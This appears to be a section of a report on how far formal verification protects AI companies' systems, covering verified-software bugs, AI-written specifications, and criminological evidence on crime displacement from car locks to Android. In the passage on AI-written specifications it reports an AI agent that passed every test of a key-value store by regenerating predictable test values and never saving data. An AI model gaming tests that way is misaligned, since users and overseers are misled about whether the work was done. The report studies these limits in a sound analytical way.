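HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who produced a message or a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. A verified implementation would have computed every signature exactly as they intended, but it would have been just as vulnerable to the attack that Anthropic published in July 2026.

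HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in a lattice could be used in an attack, but they didn't know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, found one in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

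For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical, but users would need keys twice as long to get the promised security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

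Nobody had deployed HAWK, and experts had studied it for only two years. The same model attacked AES, the most widely used cipher, which experts have studied for decades. Its best attack worked only on a weakened version with 7 of the 10 rounds, and was still far too slow to use. Established ciphers have held up so far, so newer post-quantum schemes are the bigger concern. An AI company that adopts one should be able to replace it quickly, because verifying the code would not give the company more time to do so.

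### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

These four cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them where failures usually occur. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took a more systematic approach in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spending over eight months reviewing and testing three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines fail or messages arrive late. AI infrastructure relies on similar software, such as etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores the state of a cluster.

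| Layer | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved any program if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed after the team switched off its handling of duplicate requests |
| Verified protocol | 0 | None |

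The build tool's bug was dangerous because a second bug triggered it. The prover that came with IronFleet crashed on start-up because its package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. The build tool read only the first line of output, found no errors there and missed the crash message that followed. It would then have approved even a program whose specification was simply "false".

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because the researchers specifically searched for them. They counted twelve reports of such bugs from a single year in four unverified systems, including etcd. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. One of the eleven shim-layer bugs involved a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function crashed when it ran out of stack memory, because the proof treated memory as unlimited.

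Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of bugs in verified components to redundancy. A verified component violates a proven property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the checker, hides it. Code in the shim layer has no such backup, so one mistake is enough to cause a bug. But the interfaces that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, and the team's testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

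### Fine print and side effects

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which may not cover the disaster that occurs. Even experts find the fine print hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

Some of the assumptions behind a proof aren't written down. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel stops separated programs from passing information to each other through stored data. The team warned that the proof could miss a processor register that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one in the ARM chip for which they had verified seL4. One program could leave a signal in it for the next to read. The model of the chip didn't include the register because the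 kernel didn't use it.

Murray and van Oorschot use "side effects" to mean the changes people make to a system so that a proof will go through. Ideally, the code changes and operating restrictions that a proof requires would be the same ones that would stop real attacks. In practice, the proof may require changes that only slow the system down, and its model may leave out defences that would stop real attacks. Some required changes could even create new weaknesses. For example, seL4's developers added a scheduler for the information-flow proof, and it may let programs signal to each other through timing.

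When a protocol is changed to make it easier to analyse, the resulting proof may not apply to the original. Two researchers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse its key exchange by standard methods. They proved the modified protocol secure, but it lost the original's advantage of setting up a connection in a single round trip. The proof didn't show whether the original was insecure or merely awkward to analyse.

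Murray and van Oorschot present these as thought experiments and do not measure how often P and A differ. In the 123-library project the overlap was probably large, since Claude's repairs fixed real bugs. Their argument applies more to operating restrictions. A data centre that had to disable device interrupts to satisfy seL4's information-flow proof would lose a lot of performance, and its engineers would be tempted to turn the interrupts back on.

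### Does the boundary show where to look?

Galois, a company that does verification, makes a good case in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that KRACK didn't invalidate the WPA2 proofs, because they never covered the behaviour that the attack exploited. Galois also thinks a proof helps reviewers by showing them which parts they can skip, as Klein said of seL4.

Bhargavan reports that HACL*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source and about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in their specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. A reviewer who started with the connecting code would read about 1% of the library. The Fonseca study and the lean-zip fuzzing also found bugs outside the verified code.

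The reply works only if people know what the proofs cover. The libcrux documentation misstated this, and seL4's developers could not see that their chip model lacked a piece of state. With KRACK, any expert could have noticed that nobody had analysed the two halves together, but nobody found the attack until 2017. Galois itself warns that researchers tend to overstate their proofs in abstracts and introductions, which discourages others from checking the rest. An auditor should therefore first rerun every proof with all checks enabled, then examine the interfaces.

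### When AI writes the specification too

The redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues describe depends on the code and the specification having different mistakes. If one AI system writes both, the same misunderstanding can appear in each, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus collect evidence on how often AI-written specifications are wrong. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original paper on the protocol etcd uses, which passed every check but bore little relation to etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

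Another benchmark gave AI systems a false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x. One system declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. The specification for a data centre's hypervisor could contain a similar error. If it assumed, somewhere in its thousands of lines, that only one virtual machine ever runs, a proof that virtual machines can't read each other's memory would be valid but would give no assurance about a server running several.

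AI systems also exploit omissions in requirements. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent made it six times faster and passed every test, but the new store didn't save anything. The agent had noticed that the test values were predictable, so it made the store regenerate them on request. Nobody had written down that the store must save what users give it. Krentsel and colleagues think adding more AI reviewers wouldn't reliably catch this, because the reviewers would work from the same incomplete requirements.

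There are ways to test a specification. DeepMind put old bugs back into Signal's code to see whether the proofs would catch them, and Fonseca and colleagues did much the same with IronFleet. Fonseca's team also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value, which exposed the missing rule about duplicates. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. AI can do most of this work cheaply, but people still have to decide whether a behaviour is what they wanted.

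For some software, there may be no settled view of what it should do. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay for Galois, Mike Dodds argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels are unusual because their users broadly agree on what they should do, and that rarely changes. He thinks a web browser may have no precise and coherent specification. An AI system could still write one for a browser, or for the software that schedules training jobs, but it would be making decisions that nobody had made before, and engineers would have to review them as policy decisions.

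In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved. When proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them and colleagues examined the theorems closely, so readers could assume that a verified compiler had a meaningful proof. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi uses the title phrase for the result, which is verification that was actually carried out but "covers less than it appears to cover".

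Keles credits the announcements about the 123 libraries and Signal with stating their limits clearly. Marketing still often calls software "verified" without stating such limits. This matters to an AI company choosing a hypervisor to isolate its model weights from other programs, because the company needs to know which properties the vendor proved, for which processor and settings, and whether the checker has run on the version it will install.

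## Whether offenders move when one kind of crime is blocked

An attacker who finds no flaw in a company's verified software may bribe an engineer, attack another company or give up. Criminologists have studied the same choice for decades, because critics often object that new locks, cameras and police patrols only move crime elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns burglars, car thieves and drug dealers, and some concerns terrorists. None of it concerns the theft of AI models, but it gives some idea of what determines d, the fraction of blocked attackers who succeed by another route.

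### Six kinds of displacement

Criminologists distinguish six ways in which crime can move.

| Kind | Ordinary crime | Attacks on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Car thieves move to a car park without cameras | Attackers try a data centre in another country |
| Temporal | Burglars wait until the patrols end | Attackers wait for an update that nobody has verified |
| Target | Thieves take older cars with weaker locks | Attackers choose a rival company with weaker software |
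| Tactical | Burglars use the front door because a gate blocks the back | Attackers bribe an engineer to copy the same model weights |
| Offence type | Burglars turn to shoplifting | Attackers sabotage a training run instead of stealing the model |
| Perpetrator | A new dealer replaces one whom police arrested | A new hacking group replaces one that police broke up |

Changing the attack route is tactical displacement, because the attacker pursues the same goal by another method. Tampering with a supplier's software is also tactical if the supplier is only a way into the AI company. Target displacement matters more to the industry than to any one company. If thieves leave a verified company for an unverified rival, verification looks like a complete success in the first company's records, but the number of stolen models stays the same. Perpetrator displacement happens when police remove offenders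 but leave the opportunity in place. It matters least here because proofs remove the opportunity and leave the offenders.

A measure can also reduce crime outside the place or target it protects, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study of car crime for the British Home Office, gives the example of cameras in a car park. Thieves might move to the car park next door, or the cameras might put them off stealing altogether, in which case thefts fall next door too. An attacker who can't tell which of a company's programs have been formally verified might likewise give up on all of them.

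Morgan and colleagues use a separate word, switching, for changes in offending that no preventive measure caused. Thefts of mobile phones rose sharply in Britain in the late 1990s while thefts of car stereos fell, perhaps because far more people were carrying phones. Observers could easily mistake switching at AI companies for an effect of verification. If bribery attempts increase in the years after a company verifies its software, the cause may be that its models have become more valuable.

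### Why a blocked offender might give up

One theory treats the motivation to offend as fixed, so it predicts that blocking one kind of crime will shift all of it elsewhere. Critics call this view hydraulic because it treats crime like water under pressure, which escapes through another outlet when one is blocked. The criminologist Nick Tilley challenged it with a thought experiment. If blocked offenders always found another crime, removing every lock and alarm in the country would not increase crime, which is hard to believe.

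The rival theory holds that crime depends on opportunity and that offenders roughly weigh the likely reward against the effort and risk, so a blocked offender moves only if the next-best crime is still worth committing. Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars and found that 43% would look for another target after a failed attempt. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

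A small calculation shows what this theory implies for AI companies. Let V be the value of a stolen model to the attacker, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c its cost, including the risk of getting caught. The attempt is worth making if V × p − c is above zero. To use made-up figures, suppose a software attack succeeds half the time and costs 1, while bribery succeeds one time in five and costs 4.

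| Attacker | Software attack | Bribery | If proofs block the software attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the model at 10 | 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 | 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2 | Gives up |
| Values the model at 1,000 | 1,000 × 0.5 − 1 = 499 | 1,000 × 0.2 − 4 = 196 | Switches to bribery |

The second attacker switches but succeeds less often, so if every attacker were like this one and tried only once, displacement would still be partial. But an attacker who made ten independent bribery attempts, at a total cost of 40, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. In practice, a failed bribe may alert the company and make the next one harder. Still, the two theories make similar predictions about an attacker who badly wants one particular model and can afford to keep trying. Their predictions differ mainly for attackers with less at stake.

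### Measuring displacement

Bowers and Johnson devised the standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which they presented in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). It compares crime in three areas before and after a preventive measure:

- T is the number of crimes in the target area, where the measure applies.
- Z is the number in the buffer zone around it, where displaced crime would most likely go.
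- C is the number in a control area, which is similar but far enough away to be unaffected.

With 1 for the period before and 2 for the period after, the quotient is

*WDQ = (Z₂/C₂ − Z₁/C₁) / (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)*

Dividing by C removes any general rise or fall in crime. The denominator is then the change in the target area relative to the control, and the numerator is the same measure for the buffer zone.

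The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre on police methods, works through an example using counts from a real project that used measures such as better lighting and fencing.

| Area | Before | After | Before, divided by control | After, divided by control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 207 | 110 | 0.672 | 0.346 | −0.326 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.494 | −0.084 |
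| Control | 308 | 318 | | | |

The quotient is −0.084 / −0.326, or about 0.26. (The Center prints 0.411, but its counts do not give that result.) The target area would have had about 214 crimes if it had followed the control area. It had 110, so the project prevented about 104. By the same calculation, the buffer zone had 27 fewer crimes than expected, or 26% of 104, so the benefit spread to the buffer zone.

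If the buffer zone had instead ended with 210 crimes, 26 more than expected, the quotient would have been −0.25, meaning that a quarter of the prevented crime had moved into the buffer zone. At −1, displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the intervention has made things worse overall. These readings apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* therefore also lists two simpler measures, one for the fall in the target area alone and one for the fall relative to the control.

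The same formula works for attack routes, with software as the target area and the other routes as the buffer zone. At the imaginary company, break-ins through software flaws fell from six to one after verification, while those by other routes rose from four to six. If similar companies saw no change, the quotient is (6 − 4) / (1 − 6) = −0.4, which is −d.

A real company would struggle to calculate it. With so few incidents, one extra bribery case unrelated to the proofs would move the result from −0.4 to −0.6. A control group may also be impossible to find, because once somebody repairs and verifies a widely used open-source library, every company can adopt it at about the same time.

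### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 102 of the evaluations allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and these yielded 574 observations. Two reviewers judged 26% of the observations to be "consistent with" displacement and 27% with diffusion.

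The 26% is the share of observations that showed any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that moved. A rise in crime nearby may also have had another cause. The Center recommends treating the figures only as a general guide. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient, and the results suggested that displacement, where it occurred, cancelled only part of the gain.

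An earlier review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, by Hesseling (1994), covered 55 studies. Morgan and colleagues report that 33 found some displacement, but never enough to offset the whole benefit. Sixteen found neither displacement nor diffusion, and six found only diffusion. Displacement looks more common in this review partly because it counted whole studies, so a study that checked for several kinds of displacement was counted as finding displacement if it found any one of them.

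Research on hot-spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few streets or addresses with the most crime, supports the same conclusion. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, by Braga, Turchan and colleagues, is the 2019 edition of a review published by the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 27 of the studies assigned places to extra policing at random. Sixty-two of the tests reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to see more crime.

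Results varied between cities. In Philadelphia, foot patrols in 60 violent places reduced street violence by 23% compared with 60 similar places. Some of the violence moved nearby, but less than the patrols prevented. In Jersey City, researchers observed a drug market and a prostitution area during a police operation and interviewed people the police had arrested. Drug activity fell by 58% and prostitution by 45%, and the offenders had not moved to the surrounding streets. In Newark, a single operation reduced assaults in the streets around the targeted area but increased robberies there.

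All this is good evidence against the idea that crime always moves in full. It is weaker evidence for AI security because most of the studies measured movement between places. Researchers can do that with ordinary police records, by counting crimes in the surrounding streets. To detect a change of method, they need to know how offenders committed each crime and guess in advance which methods might replace the blocked one. Only 49 of Guerette and Bowers's 574 observations concerned changes of method, and the studies behind them were mostly too poorly designed to give a reliable rate. Evaluators also rarely checked for some other kinds of displacement, but found them more often when they did. They checked for temporal displacement in 5% of the observations and found it in 36% of those, and they checked for target displacement in 14% and found it in 33% of those, compared with 23% for movement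 between places.

Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied how burglars changed their methods after a scheme blocked access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars increasingly came in through the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. This closely parallels an attacker who can't get in through the software and targets the staff instead. Because such a shift can take time, an AI company that checked for displacement only a few months after verifying its software could miss it.

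### Locks on every car or only on new ones

In 1961 West Germany made anti-theft devices compulsory on new cars and on all but the slowest motorcycles, and required them on vehicles already on the road within a year. Manufacturers chose a lock that stops the steering wheel from turning. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that thefts of motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Earlier researchers had reported a 63% fall in car thefts, but they had compared a 1960 figure that included motorcycles with a 1963 figure that left them out.

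Britain fitted the same kind of lock only to new cars, from 1970 and 1971. By 1973, new cars' share of thefts in the study sample had fallen from 20.9% to 5.1%, but the risk to older cars had nearly doubled, and the national total was 42% higher than in 1969. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since car crime was rising. But the locks clearly didn't reduce the total at first, and only 37% of London's cars had them, so thieves could steal unprotected cars instead.

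German thieves had fewer unprotected cars to turn to, and many seem to have taken mopeds and motorcycles instead, which made up 70% of vehicle thefts by 1980. Slow mopeds were exempt from the rule, and a thief can lift the front wheel of a locked motorcycle and push it away. Germany then began enforcing helmet use, which made it risky to ride off on a stolen motorcycle without a helmet. Morgan and colleagues report that motorcycle thefts fell by around 100,000 within six years. They mention some displacement to cars and Webb saw none, but in both accounts most of the drop in motorcycle thefts did not reappear as car thefts.

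Electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, provide a second test. They appeared in seven countries at about the same time but spread at different speeds. Morgan and colleagues estimated when half the vehicles in each country had an immobiliser and compared the change in recorded thefts over the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Half of vehicles protected | Five years before | Five years after |
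|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell similarly after the halfway point despite widely different earlier trends, and in North America both the immobilisers and the falls came six years later, so a coincidence is unlikely. But thefts in England and Wales were already falling fast, and Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the total decline there.

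Some of the remaining thieves began breaking into houses to take car keys, or robbing drivers of them. This tactical displacement did more harm per car, because a burglary or robbery is worse for the victim than the theft of a parked car. An attacker who steals an employee's password because the software has no exploitable flaw is doing much the same thing. Even so, by 2013 vehicle crime in England and Wales had fallen to about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, so offenders can apparently change tactics while the total number of offences still falls a long way.

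The comparison works better across a whole industry than within a single company. Verifying a library that every company uses resembles the German rule, and verifying one company's private software resembles fitting locks to new British cars. Within a company, though, the routes can all lead to the same target. Locks on half of all cars protect those cars from hot-wiring, but closing half the routes to a set of model weights leaves all the weights exposed through the other half.

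### A hidden radio transmitter

Thieves could often tell a new car from an old one and choose accordingly, but they could not tell which cars had LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Ayres and Levitt argue in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that visible precautions such as deadbolts may push crime onto unprotected neighbours, while hidden ones may protect everybody, because criminals don't know whom to avoid.

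Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of their study, reports declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and nearly 20% in Los Angeles. These effects are surprisingly large given that the company's data suggested fewer than 2% of vehicles typically had a transmitter after five years. Morgan and colleagues report Ayres and Levitt's explanation that a few prolific thieves stole a great many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals a hundred cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. Morgan and colleagues still doubt that LoJack started the nationwide fall in car theft, which began in 1991, when few markets had LoJack.

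In Mexico, by contrast, LoJack transmitters were installed on a particular model of car in one state, with a lot of publicity. Thieves knew exactly which cars to avoid, so they moved to neighbouring states, where the same model had no transmitter. Thefts of that model fell in the first state and rose in the neighbouring ones.

Published proofs are more like the Mexican scheme, because attackers can see which programs to leave alone. Hidden alarms inside a network, such as a fake file of model weights that alerts the company when someone opens it, are closer to LoJack in Boston, because they can catch an intruder who came in by any route. Keeping the proofs secret would be a poor way to get the same effect, since outsiders could no longer find mistakes like those in libcrux. It would also be impossible for open-source software whose proofs are part of the public code.

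### Airport metal detectors

In January 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell steeply, as William Landes documented in a 1978 study. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, examined other kinds of terrorist attack as well, using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each kind from earlier numbers of every kind, with a term for each new policy from the date it began. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Stronger defences at embassies reduced attempts to seize hostages inside buildings but increased assassinations in the long run.

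The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's work, describes a one-for-one substitution in which hijackings fell but the total number of incidents did not. If an AI company counted only attacks through software flaws, as Landes counted only hijackings when he studied metal detectors, its defences would look successful even if attackers had switched to other methods.

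CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the total rose, fell or stayed the same. Taken at face value, the two figures imply displacement of about 108%, far above what is typical for burglary or car theft.

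Counting incidents also hides differences in harm. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s. If displacement was one for one, metal detectors may have increased casualties in that decade. But averages from the 1970s leave out rare disasters. The hijackings of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and a judgement about airport security as a whole would have to include the chance of preventing attacks on that scale.

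Hijackers also found ways past the metal detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a series of hijackings between 1978 and 1981 in which some attackers used plastic guns and others threatened to ignite bottles of what they said was flammable liquid. The detectors still found metal as reliably as before, but the screening assumed that a weapon would contain metal. Spectre similarly exploits processor behavior that a proof's model leaves out.

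The evidence for one-for-one substitution is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Four of the five studies that Lum and colleagues pooled used data from the same two decades, so in effect they analysed the same event several times. There was no control group, and terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s. A summary of counter-terrorism research published by Public Safety Canada, the Canadian government's security department, found hardly any high-quality evaluations, though it also raises the possibility of substitution after metal detectors were introduced.

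Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether American security measures after September 2001 moved attacks from targets inside the United States to American targets abroad. They found no support for this, and the measures appeared to affect targets in both places. Their result is compatible with that of Enders and Sandler, who tested whether attackers changed methods. The United States also went to war against al-Qaeda in those years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of guards and barriers.

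### From car thieves to intelligence services

Criminals who scan the internet for servers with a known flaw resemble the thieves who preferred older British cars, in that they want an easy target and don't care whose it is. If verification removes the flaw, most of them will probably look for another company's server or give up, and few will start recruiting employees as insiders. The car studies therefore suggest that tactical displacement among these attackers would be limited. The studies can't be used to estimate how limited, because the costs and risks of hacking are so different from those of stealing a car.

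One difference between burglary and online attacks is distance. Burglars mostly work in areas they know, which is a large part of why blocked burglaries don't simply move across town. Online attackers can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby, so target displacement should be easier than the crime reviews suggest. Unfamiliar methods may still hold attackers back, since someone who is good at exploiting software may have no idea how to bribe an engineer. But criminals can hire one another, and Morgan and colleagues point out that instructions for defeating a security measure now spread quickly online. Payment-card fraud and other digital crimes are a better guide on this point than burglary.

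An intelligence service that wants the weights of one particular model won't settle for another company's customer records, and it can spend years on the task. In the calculation above, it has a very high V and can make many attempts. Terrorist groups are the closest comparison in these studies because they also plan, have budgets and can choose among several methods. A hijacking and a kidnapping both produced hostages, publicity and bargaining power, so one could replace the other. A software exploit and a bribed engineer can both produce the same file of weights, so they are, if anything, closer substitutes.

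Intelligence services may be slower than terrorist groups to switch methods, though. Spies usually want to avoid the attention that terrorists seek, and a failed attempt to recruit an engineer can expose an agent or cause a diplomatic crisis. Substitution is also harder to measure in espionage. Researchers can count terrorist attacks because the news reports them, but successful espionage may stay hidden for decades, so nobody could calculate a displacement quotient for it with any confidence. The metal-detector studies make heavy substitution by organised attackers plausible, but they don't establish a rate for intelligence services.

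A well-funded intelligence service may not have to switch methods, because it can try several at once. Suppose it attacks the software, with a 50% chance of success, and also tries to bribe an employee, with a 20% chance. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. Proofs that closed the software route completely would cut this to 20%, and none of the remaining risk would be displaced, because the bribery was already under way. If the service then moved its hacking budget into recruitment and doubled the chance of a successful bribe, the risk would rise to 40%, still a third lower than before the proofs. Of those 40 percentage points, 20 would be displaced risk and 20 would be the original bribery risk, which the proofs never covered.

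## Where attackers went after earlier digital defences

Four digital defences resemble formal verification more closely than steering locks or metal detectors do. Banks put chips on payment cards, Google moved Android towards safer programming languages, cryptocurrency developers got better at securing their code, and police seized websites that sell attacks. Each measure narrowed one route and left others open. None was a controlled experiment, and other things changed at the same time.

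### Chips on payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every swipe, so a thief who copies the stripe has a working copy of the card. A chip uses a secret key, which never leaves the chip, to compute a new code for each payment. British banks and shops switched to chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. The chip isn't used when a customer types a card number into a website.

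Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in older machines, and criminals went on copying the stripes. They typically used the copies in countries without chip readers, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banking industry's count of fraud. UK Finance says the long fall in counterfeiting began in 2008 and credits both British chips and the later spread of chips abroad. The United States adopted chips late. Its card networks began to hold shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud in October 2015, and British counterfeit losses fell by about two-thirds between 2016 and 2019. An AI company that verifies a new login system but keeps the old one running for compatibility has the same weakness as a chip card with a stripe.

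| British losses | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £8.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | £432.3m | £452.6m | £423.5m |
| Payments by deceived customers | No comparable figure | £420.7m | £576.4m |

Total losses fell slightly after 2016, even if some counterfeiters moved to remote purchases. Remote-purchase cases rose by 1.76 million a year, but counterfeit cases fell by only 90,000, so one-for-one switching would explain about 5% of the increase. People also spent more by card and bought more online, which gave criminals more to steal. Total card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending. However, these figures start roughly ten years after the switch to chips, so they miss the period when counterfeiters had most reason to change methods.

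Banks later added one-time passcodes, which customers enter to approve an online purchase. Criminals began tricking customers into revealing the codes, and UK Finance says this is now a common way to misuse cards. It also credits the codes with reducing the average loss. Between 2016 and 2025, remote-purchase cases multiplied by 2.22, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Total losses therefore fell by only about 2%, and more than twice as many cards were involved.

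The bottom row of the table looks like stronger evidence of displacement. From 2020 to 2025, losses from payments the account holder never authorised fell by £80 million, while losses from payments that customers were tricked into making rose by £156 million. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, say in a foreword to the figures that criminals exploit human behaviour instead of technical flaws.

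The growth in scam losses came from false investments, fake sales, romance scams and demands for fees in advance. These may involve different criminals from those who broke into accounts, so the growth does not support a simple switch from break-ins to deception. A criminal who can no longer break into an account might pose as the victim's bank or supplier and ask for the money, but losses from these scams fell from more than £210 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Victims of investment and romance scams also sometimes take years to report them, so some of the 2025 losses began much earlier.

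### Memory-safe languages in Android

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, for new code. These languages prevent most errors that let a program read past the end of a block of memory. The effect is similar to proving one narrow property of all new code. The team left most of the old C and C++ in place because flaws become rarer as code ages. Google (2024) estimates that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

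Memory-safe languages greatly reduced the flaws they were designed to prevent. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is imprecise because it depends on a single flaw, found in five million lines and fixed before release. Even if the true rate were fifty times higher, it would still be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

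To find out whether other flaws replaced memory-safety flaws, we need counts as well as shares. Google (2022) gives the number of memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 2022, and the 2024 post adds a later year. We calculated the last column below from the other two. For example, 223 memory-safety flaws are 76% of a total of about 293, which leaves about 70 flaws of other types.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws, calculated |
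|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | About 150 |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% | About 115 |
| 2025 | No count | Below 20% | No count |

Flaws unrelated to memory safety therefore rose in number as well as share. Between 2019 and 2022 they increased by about 80 while memory-safety flaws fell by 138, which would suggest displacement of nearly 60%. By 2024 the increase since 2019 was about 45, against a fall of 187, which would suggest displacement of roughly a quarter. The total number of flaws had halved over those five years.

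Preventing buffer overflows doesn't make programmers write more permission errors, so the mechanism can't be quite the same as with burglars. People who search for flaws may have turned to other types when memory errors became scarce. Android also grew, and Google points out that apps mostly reach the operating system through Java code, where logic errors are the main kind of flaw. Better testing and a hardened memory allocator, which Google introduced in the same years, may also explain some of the decline in memory errors. Google doubts that they explain most of it, because other projects adopted these tools without a similar decline.

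The replacement flaws were less dangerous. In 2022 memory-safety errors were 36% of Android's flaws, but 86% of those Google rated critical and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. A typical permission error exposes one kind of data, and only to an app already on the phone, whereas an attacker who corrupts memory can often take over a whole program and everything it can reach. So in the earlier calculation, h (the harm of a displaced attack relative to the one it replaces) was probably well below 1.

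The 2025 share can't be applied to 2026. Google fixed 180 Android flaws in September and 25 in October, according to *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026), a report by the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. It fixed 216 in November, according to Abdullahi's *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (2026). These swings probably reflect how hard people searched and when Google released its fixes more than how safely programmers wrote the code.

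Counts of flaws also leave out what attackers did. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, in mobile devices in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. These figures don't show the steady decline seen in the table. One reason is that phones became harder to attack, so several attacks in 2025 needed three or more flaws in sequence, and each flaw in an attack is counted separately.

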